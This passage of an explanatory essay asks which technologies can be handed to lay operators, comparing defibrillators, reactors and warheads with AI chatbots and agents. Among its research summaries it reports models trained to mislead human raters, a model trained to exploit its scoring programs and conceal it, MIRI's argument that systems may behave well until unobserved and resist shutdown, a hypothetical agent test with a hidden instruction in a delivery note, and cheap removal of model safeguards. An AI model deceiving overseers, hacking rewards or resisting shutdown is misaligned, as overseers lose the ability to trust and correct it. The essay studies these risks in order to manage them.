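4. If so, the device charges itself and prompts the rescuer to stand clear and press a button. (Some models deliver the shock on their own.)
5. If not, the device does not allow a shock, and it prompts him to continue with chest compressions if the patient needs them.

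VUMC News' *Study: use of automated external defibrillators in children is accurate* (2003) adds that the device sets the dose of the shock. If a panicked rescuer attaches the pads to someone who has only fainted, pressing the button should not deliver a shock, no matter how often he presses it. The device also withholds the shock from a heart with no electrical activity, because a shock would not restart it.

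This is engineered safety, so it can fail. The defibrillator's program can miss a rhythm that needs a shock or recommend a shock for one that does not. BestBETs' *The Use of Automatic External Defibrillators in Children* summarises a test on recordings of children's heartbeats. The device recognised 96% of the recordings of ventricular fibrillation but only 71% of those of rapid ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can also be deadly. It never recommended a shock for a rhythm that did not need one. A designer who has to choose would usually prefer missed shocks to unneeded ones, because an unneeded shock could harm a working heart.

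### Sixth-graders and paramedics

In *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator*, Gundry, Comess and colleagues (1999) staged a mock cardiac arrest with a mannequin. They timed 15 children, aged about 11 or 12, who had never used an AED, and 22 emergency technicians and paramedics. The children took 90 seconds on average from entering the scene to delivering the shock, and the professionals took 67. Everyone put the pads in suitable places and kept clear of the mannequin during the shock.

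A later simulation found more mistakes. In *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, 90 lay people used an AED on a mannequin, some alone and some with guidance over a voice or video call. Twenty-two put a pad in the wrong place, 25 left the cover on a pad and 11 did not connect the cable. The most common mistake, made by 85 of the 90, was failing to clear other people away before the shock.

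The children in Gundry's study kept their own hands off the mannequin, which is easier than taking charge of a crowd. The high failure rate also fits the usual order of safety measures, which ranks built-in protections above instructions. The AED checks the heart rhythm itself, which few rescuers could do, but it cannot detect a bystander holding the patient's hand, so it has to rely on an instruction.

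Guidance from a caller helped people switch the device on in about half the time, but the whole task took 94 seconds with a voice call and 107 with a video call, compared with 84 for people working alone. A little preparation may be more useful. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) tested 236 medical students in their first week of study and found that they did better after brief instruction than before it.

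### Counting survivors in shopping malls

These tests used mannequins, so they could not show whether giving AEDs to lay people saves lives. *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Public Access Defibrillation Trial Investigators, 2004) tested this in 24 regions of the United States and Canada. The investigators recruited 993 "community units", such as shopping malls, recreation centres and apartment complexes, and randomly assigned each to one of two emergency plans. In one, volunteers learned to call for help and perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which combines chest compressions with rescue breaths. In the other, they also learned to use an AED kept on the premises.

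More than 19,000 volunteers took part between 2000 and 2003. Over an average of 21.5 months per unit, there were 235 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | CPR only | CPR and AED |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 497 | 496 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 107 | 128 |
| Patients shocked with an AED before ambulance treatment or by others outside the ambulance service | 2 | 44 |
| Survivors who left hospital | 15 | 30 |

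The units with AEDs had twice as many survivors (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.77). The volunteers gave no inappropriate shocks. The few adverse events included distress after a rescue attempt and thefts of the AEDs.

The investigators compared numbers of survivors because they did not trust the survival rates. Volunteers with an AED might report more emergencies, and an early heart recording makes it easier to confirm an arrest. Both would raise the number of arrests recorded in the AED group. Dividing survivors by arrests gives 23% with AEDs and 14% without, a smaller difference than the one between the numbers of survivors.

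Medical emergencies were not part of these volunteers' jobs, but they had trained until they were competent and had refresher sessions. The trial therefore supports AEDs within an organised plan, and the investigators warned against applying its result to places without one. Only two people survived in the residential buildings, one in each group. Most cardiac arrests happen at home, too far from a device in a shopping mall for it to help.

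### A chatbot that knew the answer

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford ran a comparable trial of AI chatbots, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. They and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), these included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly exhausted and out of breath.

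The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

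The scores below come from Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), a Reuters story, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using other methods | Over 40% for those who used a search engine | No worse than people using a model |

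Nearly all the loss of accuracy in naming the condition came from putting a person between the scenario and the model. A participant who copied out the whole scenario would probably have received the right diagnosis. In choosing the right action, however, the models were wrong about 44% of the time even when given every detail, and adding a person lowered accuracy by only another 12 percentage points. Better conversations alone would therefore not have made these models safe to rely on for deciding whether someone needs an ambulance.

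### What the patients left out

CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that about half the mistakes seemed to come from the users. One participant told a model about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

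Two other participants were given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that he had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told him to go to hospital. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o advised lying down in a dark room.

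Mahdi says nobody knows why the answers differed so much. But the word "suddenly" is medically important, since doctors treat a severe headache that starts within seconds as a warning sign of bleeding. A lay person has no reason to think that this word matters more than "terrible". The fusion user had a similar problem in not knowing which question to ask, but the lay person already knew the missing fact.

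The models' answers also often mixed good and bad recommendations, and participants could not tell which were which. One model gave an emergency phone number with too few digits. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that the models in Bean's trial often named the right condition during the conversation, but the final decision did not reflect it. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

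An AED avoids most of this because its pads measure the crucial evidence, the heart rhythm, so the rescuer never has to describe it. The device then gives one instruction at a time. A chatbot usually has only the user's words. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and the tidy cases in medical benchmarks. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

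### Would newer models do better?

The three models were among the best available in late 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company's current models are much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions could help a lot, because even someone who knows no medicine can say whether a headache came on suddenly. But these are OpenAI's own claims, and if the old model asked a follow-up question in 5% of conversations, for example, the new one would still ask in only 30%.

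As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models and human participants. Mahdi's team plans further studies in other languages and over time. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* includes tests of models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but as a demonstration without new patients. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, published in March 2026, also used written cases, and the model it tested repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action for urgent symptoms.

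Tests without human users are cheap and can expose a bad model, but they cannot show that people will use a good one well. Bean and colleagues had language models play patients, but the results did not predict how well real people would do.

Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out a weakness in the trial: the participants were asking about invented illnesses, and people may behave differently when they are ill themselves. Real patients can answer questions about their pain that a scenario doesn't cover, but they may be frightened or confused, and they have no written description of their symptoms to work from. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models' exam scores were misleading, but it gives a less certain estimate of how often real patients make mistakes.

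### How to run the test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes detailed guidance on testing medical devices with the people who will use them. It first issued the guidance in 2016 and revised it in August 2026 as *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. Two consultancies, Research Collective and Emergo by UL, report that the revision mainly updated definitions and paperwork and left the approach to testing unchanged. The details below come from the 2016 text.

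Participants should resemble the real users, and lay people and professionals count as separate groups. The manufacturer's own staff should almost never take part. Participants should get training only if real users will, and some time should pass between the training and the test, because people forget.

Nobody may coach the participants through the task. For an AED sold to the public, each person gets one attempt, since a rescuer in a real emergency gets no practice run. The FDA warns that testing a home dialysis machine in a conference room may not show what happens in somebody's home. For an AED, a realistic test would include noise, time pressure and bystanders who get in the way.

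Observers should also record "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake that could cause harm but recovers in time. Suppose that 1 user in 100 injures someone with a device, but 1 in 5 nearly does. A test with 15 people has a 14% chance of including an injury, but a 96% chance of including at least one close call. Interviews come at the end and use neutral questions. They cannot replace observation, because people often don't notice their own mistakes.

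If the test reveals a serious problem, the manufacturer has to show with new data that its remedy works. Promising more training or a clearer manual is not enough. Some errors persist despite such remedies. The FDA describes people who read a warning to disinfect a finger before a blood test and understood the risk of infection, but skipped the step because, they said, "that's just not how I do it".

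The makers of an AI agent could use the same method. They could recruit garden shop owners, give each one a copy of a customer database and ask them to have the agent tidy it. The copy would contain two different customers called Anne Smith and a delivery note with a hidden instruction. It would count as a failure if an owner let the agent email the customer list to a stranger, and as a close call if the owner cancelled the email just before it left the outbox.

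The results would not stay valid as long as they do for an AED. By the time Bean's trial appeared, OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4o it tested. The FDA lets manufacturers who change a device retest only the parts of its use that the change affects. With a retrained language model, it is hard to tell which parts those are.

### What fifteen people can show

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. The formula for repeated use also gives the chance that an error made by a share p of users appears at least once among n independent participants:

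1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a test with 15 people, the chance that at least one of them makes an error that 10% of users make is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%, but it is only 14% for an error that 1% of users make.

| Share of users who make the error | 15 participants | 100 participants | 300 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 54% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | 95% |
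| 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 26% |

The FDA bases its figure partly on a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use a piece of software and then drew smaller samples from the group. On average, a sample of 15 found 97% of the known problems, and the worst sample found 90%. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 14%, because the known problems were only those that had come up among the 60. An error that 1% of users make has a 55% chance of not appearing among 60 people, and it would then not be counted as a known problem.

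The FDA describes the test as mainly qualitative, a way to find the confusing parts of a design and learn why they confuse people. Fifteen participants is a sensible number for that purpose. The FDA does not claim that a test of this size can measure how often an error happens, and it is close to useless for showing that a rare and terrible error will not happen.

The rule of three gives a quick estimate of what a clean result can rule out. If nobody fails in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

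(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

With 15 participants, the limit is 3/15, or 20% (the exact figure is 18%, because p is not very small here). Gundry's 15 children all placed their pads well, but the true failure rate could still have been nearly one in five. In the later simulation, about a quarter of the lay people placed the pads wrongly.

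Even a large trial can include few shocks. In the Public Access Defibrillation trial, 46 patients with confirmed arrests received a shock from an AED outside the ambulance service. If none of those shocks was inappropriate, the rule puts the upper limit on the rate of inappropriate shocks at about 6%. Stronger evidence that AEDs rarely give a wrong shock has to come from testing the program on large numbers of recorded heartbeats, which costs far less than collecting as many cases in a trial.

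Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. Walske's limit of one in a million for a warhead in an accident would take 3 million. The rule assumes independent trials, so repeating a test with the same few people doesn't solve the problem. Testing a thousand programmers doesn't help either if the product is for shop owners.

### Can non-experts supervise an expert machine?

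User tests need someone who knows the right answer. Doctors could mark the participants' answers in Bean's trial, but developers also want people to supervise AI systems on questions that no expert can answer. To study such supervision in advance, they use a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed in 2021. The model knows more about a subject than the participants and less than the experts. The participants try to get correct answers from it, and the experts take no part until they mark the results.

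In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult exam questions and questions about long texts they had too little time to read. People who had help from an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people without it. Bean's trial had a similar structure but the opposite result. A likely reason is that Bowman's participants had a fixed question with a short list of possible answers, while Bean's had to work out for themselves what to tell the model.

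Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. The hope is that people can spot a flaw more easily when an opponent points it out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote the text, and a program checked the quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

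*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions. Judges who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than judges who heard from a single AI adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who most needed to change their minds.

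Neither experiment quite reproduces the position of a lay operator. Khan's judges had not read the story, but they could understand any sentence from it. The shop owner cannot understand a database command, so if two systems disagreed about whether a command was safe, she might choose the system that sounded more confident.

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This can make wrong answers harder to catch, because a model can improve its ratings by being convincing without being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested people who had only a few minutes to check each answer. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming questions.

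Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, think that developers have neglected the human side of this work. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that alignment training relies on human judgement throughout, from choosing the data to overseeing the finished system. They list five bottlenecks:

- biased judgement that changes with context
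- values that differ and conflict
- limited attention and capacity for work
- difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- checking that goes no further than the checker's expertise

They argue that the cognitive and social sciences have tools for all this. They are proposing a research programme, so they have no success rate to report yet. Even if better models do more of the checking, as Anthropic's auto mode already does, people will still need evidence to decide whether to trust the checking model.

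One way psychologists measure whether people notice things is to plant a known fault and count how many people catch it. Anthropic did this by inserting a dangerous command into each tester's session. The researcher needs to know only about the planted fault, so the method can measure a supervisor's attention even when nobody can check everything else the model has done.

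## Deciding whether a technology can be handed to lay operators

User tests show how people handle a finished product, but someone also has to decide whether those people should have it. No standards body seems to have published a general procedure for that decision. The five questions below combine lessons from the reactor, the defibrillator, the warhead and the AI systems. Someone who started from aircraft or medicines might arrive at a different set of questions.

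### Five questions

1. Can the designers list the harmful outcomes in advance? They do not need to list every cause. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a shipbuilder can supply lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship.
2. Can they separate each harm from the useful function? A defibrillator can withhold a shock from a healthy heart and still give one to a quivering heart.
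3. Will the device behave in use as it did in tests? Reactor fuel responds to heat in the same way whoever is at the controls, but a chatbot's diagnosis can change when a patient describes the symptoms instead of a doctor.
4. Can someone notice a mistake and undo it in time? A lay operator often finds the noticing harder than the undoing.
5. Does the device stay safe under authorised misuse? The operator may mean harm, or may mean well and not know what the order will do.

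A device can be suitable for lay operators without good answers to all five questions. Nobody can take back a defibrillator's shock, but the device rarely allows a wrong one. A garden shop's AI agent will make mistakes, but a separate backup makes most of them easy to undo. For every serious harm, including those that an authorised operator orders, the designer needs a reliable way to prevent it or recover from it. This protection must be more reliable when the harm is worse.

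The answers in this table are judgements. They assume that someone competent has loaded the reactor's core, and that the AI agent has a limited key, a test copy and a separate backup.

| | Can designers list the harms? | Can they separate harm from function? | Does it behave as in tests? | Can people undo mistakes? | Is it safe under authorised misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIGA's controls | Yes | Yes, for a power surge | Yes | A surge stops by itself | Yes, if the operator cannot reach the fuel |
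| Defibrillator | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| Warhead | Yes | No | Probably, but nobody can test it fully | No | No |
| Launch decision | Partly | No | Nobody knows | No | No |
| Chatbot | No | For some requests | Often not | Sometimes | Partly |
| AI agent with limited access | Only by what it can reach | Partly | Not reliably | Records yes, sent messages no | Within its limits |
| Future AI more capable than its designers | No | Nobody knows how | Nobody knows | Perhaps not | Not if it simply obeys |

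Lay operators can be given the defibrillator and the reactor's controls, but not the warhead, because the explosion that makes it harmful is also its function. The launch decision does even worse on the five questions, yet the United States deliberately gives it to a lay operator, the president, because it wants an elected civilian to decide. The five questions cover only safety, and a government can have other reasons for choosing an operator.

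For the chatbot and the agent, the answer depends on what they are used for. A chatbot that helps with a wedding speech can do little harm, and the speaker can tell whether the jokes work. The same chatbot can miss a brain haemorrhage. A company would have to ask the five questions about each use, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose product.

### Perrow's normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with two properties will have accidents however well people design and run them. The first property is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly follow. The second is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that small failures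 in such a system would sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal", and *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him as saying, "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

If Perrow is right, some technologies are unfit for trained operators as well as lay ones. He concluded that nobody should build a system of this kind if its accidents would be catastrophic.

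The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons. His conference paper *Limits of safety* (1995) gives three reasons why there is a limit to how safely organisations can manage them. Extra safety devices often introduce hidden causes of failure that also affect the devices they back up. When one system fails, others quickly follow. And people inside the organisation protect their own interests, which limits what it learns from accidents and near misses.

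Sagan's best-known example dates from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The alarm system was meant to make the weapons safer, but no one had considered how it might interact with a badly wired siren during a crisis.

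### The high-reliability reply

A group at Berkeley led by the political scientist Todd La Porte had noticed that some hazardous organisations did far better than Perrow's theory suggested. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how the group closely studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. The group thought, in Sagan's summary, that well-run organisations could "compensate for well-known human frailties". In the organisations it studied, leaders put safety first, the people closest to a danger could act on it, and staff trained constantly and learned from near misses.

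Sagan presented the two schools as rivals, one optimistic and one pessimistic. La Porte denied this and described his work as a follow-up to Perrow's. Perrow disagreed and suspected that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the people they observed.

The optimists studied only organisations that they already considered reliable, so they could not tell whether unreliable ones had the same habits. Their standard of reliability was also loose. Karlene Roberts, one of the optimists, proposed counting how many times an organisation could have failed disastrously but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous activity could fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation that had a disaster every day could still pass.

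They also argue that the successful organisations were not the kind Perrow's theory describes. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it causes harm. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone landings in bad weather. These organisations' good safety records are therefore consistent with Perrow's theory.

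But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts. Redundancy adds complexity and can itself cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Removing a hazard, by contrast, usually makes a machine simpler, as with TRIGA's fuel. The fuel is also very tightly coupled, but here the coupling protects people because heat weakens the reaction almost instantly.

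Perrow's theory is therefore a good reason to distrust complicated safety systems, but it does little to justify giving up on a technology before trying to simplify it. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) credits the simple mechanical parts in warheads with preventing accidental explosions.

Software is harder to keep simple, and it can cause accidents even when every part works. Leveson describes a US Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as his test plan required. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software switched to a better-placed missile, which was live. Apparently nobody involved knew the software had this feature. More training would have helped the pilot only if his instructors had known about it.

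Leveson calls AI "unassurable" and would keep it out of nuclear command altogether. Her objection, that nobody can test AI exhaustively, predates the current generation of AI agents but also applies to them.

### When the designers do not understand it either

The devices that lay operators can use safely depend on somebody else's knowledge. The physicists knew how hot hydrogen affects neutrons, and the defibrillator's makers knew which heart rhythms need a shock. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI has no such experts. Their case, in an essay whose examples date from the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4, runs roughly as follows:

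1. A model consists of a vast array of numbers, and nobody can read off from them what it is planning.
2. Training rewards what the model does, but does not show why. A system that wants to help people and one that behaves well only until it can get away with something else would earn the same marks.
3. Developers have to train and test a system while it is too weak to do great harm. Some failures may appear only once it is strong enough to succeed at them.
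4. The first such failure could kill everyone, so nobody would get a second try.

MIRI adds that its researchers tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. It also doubts that designers can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. In its example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill.

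Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training on human ratings that helped launch ChatGPT, answered the same list of arguments in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers would have to get the first dangerous system right, but thinks they can practice on weaker models, which also flatter, mislead or exceed their instructions. Researchers can study these failures and test remedies. He also expects AI systems to do much of this research.

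Other researchers hope to find a model's problems by interpreting the numbers inside it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, conceded that developers do not understand how their own models work, but set a goal of being able to detect most problems inside a model by 2027. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) offers some experimental support. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. The fourth team, which failed, could not inspect the model's weights or training data.

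The strongest form of this reply does not require a complete understanding of a model. The designers of the TRIGA reactor did not need to track every neutron, because they found one property, the effect of heat on the fuel, that holds in every power surge and is easy to measure. If researchers could find a comparable property in AI systems, one that they could measure in weak models and rely on in strong ones, they could leave most of the detail unexplained.

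MIRI does not expect such a property to exist. It argues that competence has a simple core, because contact with reality corrects a system's false beliefs, while nothing comparable corrects its wrong goals. It also warns against training a model until a detector stops finding bad intentions, since this partly teaches the model to have intentions the detector misses.

The evidence so far comes from models weaker than the ones MIRI fears. It favours Christiano on one point, because developers do find faults before release. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. It is also encouraging that three of four teams found the aim they were looking for, but people had planted that aim, and the model could not outwit the teams. None of this justifies handing lay operators a system more capable than its designers, because the operators would be relying on knowledge that experts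 say they do not have.

### Bombs from glass and metal

An operator may understand a device perfectly and still be the wrong person to have it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to release atomic energy, such as passing a current through metal placed between two sheets of glass.

In Bostrom's imaginary history, Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but students shut out of the subject would have wondered what was so dangerous about it, and some would have worked it out. The government could then have confiscated glass and batteries, searched homes and paid informers. Bostrom expects that many cities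 would still have been destroyed.

Nick Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who would devastate civilisation, even at great harm to themselves, would probably do so with it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade.

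Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10 million belongs to this group. If a government gives a device to 1,000 randomly chosen people, the chance that any of them belongs to the group is about 1 in 10,000. If all 8 billion people can make the device, about 800 of them belong to the group. Training doesn't change these figures, because the danger comes from what people want.

Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the opposite view, that such discoveries are extremely unlikely, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". But he does not find the nuclear case reassuring. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The scarcity of bomb materials protects the public, but it is a fact of physics and not a safeguard that anyone designed.

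### Why obedience is not enough

Bostrom's bomb is a simple object, but a sufficiently capable AI system could help its user make many kinds of weapon. Much AI safety research aims to keep such a system under control, but Nielsen thinks this misses the main danger. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he points out that an entirely obedient system could do enormous damage if a doomsday cult used it. The harm depends on how much power the system provides, whether a person or the system itself uses that power.

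In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) develops this into an argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. A company can train its own model to refuse a request for a deadly virus. But armies, open-source groups and rival companies will set different limits, and can use the same methods to build less restricted models. Removing a published model's restrictions is also cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made one such model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

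Nielsen also thinks alignment research can increase the danger. Training on human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, and its success drew money and talent into the race to build stronger systems. He objects to companies treating control as the whole of safety, but he does not want them to stop aligning their models.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies deal with dangers as they appear. Governments can control laboratory equipment, manufacturers can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, police can watch for plots, and AI can help all of them. Countries dealt with the hole in the ozone layer this way. In a postscript criticising his own essay, he adds that someone in 5000 BCE might have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times more destructive power. Instead, people developed laws and better governments.

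He answers that this works only if institutions keep up, and that AI may speed up discovery more than it speeds up legislation. Neither side can settle this from past examples. The reply is strongest where the user still needs something physical, because a supplier can refuse to sell it. It is weaker for an attack on computers, which may need only the AI system and an internet connection.

The argument implies that alignment only partly addresses misuse by authorised lay operators, because an aligned agent could still help an owner who meant to harm her neighbours.

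### Is anything foolproof also useless?

Some programmers think it is a mistake to try to make things foolproof. They argue that a designer can prevent bad decisions only by preventing all decisions, and that anything powerful enough to do good can also do harm. MIRI makes a similar point about AI when it says that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could use a sponge.

An automated defibrillator decides whether to give a shock, which is the decision a lay rescuer is least able to make, and it is useful for that reason. The rescuer wants the patient to live and has no wish to interpret a heart rhythm. The device is therefore a counterexample to the objection that limiting an operator's freedom makes a technology less useful.

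TRIGA is a mixed case. It can train students and make isotopes, but its designers did give something up, because its fuel does not solve the safety problems of a large power station. The objection is right about the warhead.

Making a technology foolproof can therefore remove almost none of its usefulness or nearly all of it, depending on how far the harm can be separated from the function. Separating the two tends to be harder for general-purpose technology. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes, wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs". Still, many limits on an AI agent, such as the garden shop's delayed outbox, leave it nearly as useful.

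### Training and licensing the operator

If the answers don't show that a device is safe enough for lay operators, its developer can restrict it to trained ones. Training works if instructors know what can go wrong. A licensing exam for people who run database agents could test whether candidates can choose an access key with limited permissions, restore a backup and find two customer records that the agent had wrongly merged, but it could not cover failures that nobody had discovered.

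The Berkeley group's account shows how much the organisations it studied relied on such knowledge. Two of the researchers wrote that the people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Skilled staff offer less protection when the technology is still uncertain. NASA, for example, lost two Space Shuttles and their crews. Dulac and colleagues report that the Shuttle had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with problems its engineers had not fully resolved.

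Training does not guarantee attention. In Anthropic's coding study, professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Even when operators are trained, a licence is useful because it reduces their number, makes someone answerable for each one, and lets the authorities withdraw permission to operate. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories. Such checks address intentions as well as skill.

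Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a "high-risk" system, such as one that sorts job applicants or marks exams, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the system's maker to design it so that those people can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

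These duties are not yet in force. An amending law of 27 July postponed the high-risk rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and lifts.

The Act's requirements are much looser than those for a nuclear operator's licence. It sets no exam and does not specify how much training is enough. It does not apply to people who use AI privately, and a general chatbot or an agent that tidies a shop's customer list would not normally count as high-risk, so most lay operators will see no change.

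### Narrower versions and holding back

A developer can also give lay operators only part of the technology. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Customers would still get their DNA, and the supplier could refuse dangerous orders. An AI company could similarly sell the garden shop a tool that only finds and merges duplicate records.

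If MIRI is right about the red and blue cars, the model inside that tool would keep all its other abilities, so the limits would have to come from the software around it. A shop could rely on such limits today, but they would be less reliable with a system clever enough to look for ways past them.

MIRI's deeper objection is that a narrow product from a careful company does nothing to stop a careless one. It expects that within two years of the first developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. Whether a company narrows its system or withholds it altogether, its restraint protects its own customers but protects everyone else only if its rivals hold back too.

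Even so, a developer with doubts has good reason to wait, because it can release a system next year if the doubts prove unfounded but cannot recall weights once it has published them. Groups of scientists have sometimes held back. Some biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary molecules and which immune systems might fail to recognise. According to Nielsen, many of them recently published a joint warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. At that point nobody had made such a bacterium or put a product on sale.
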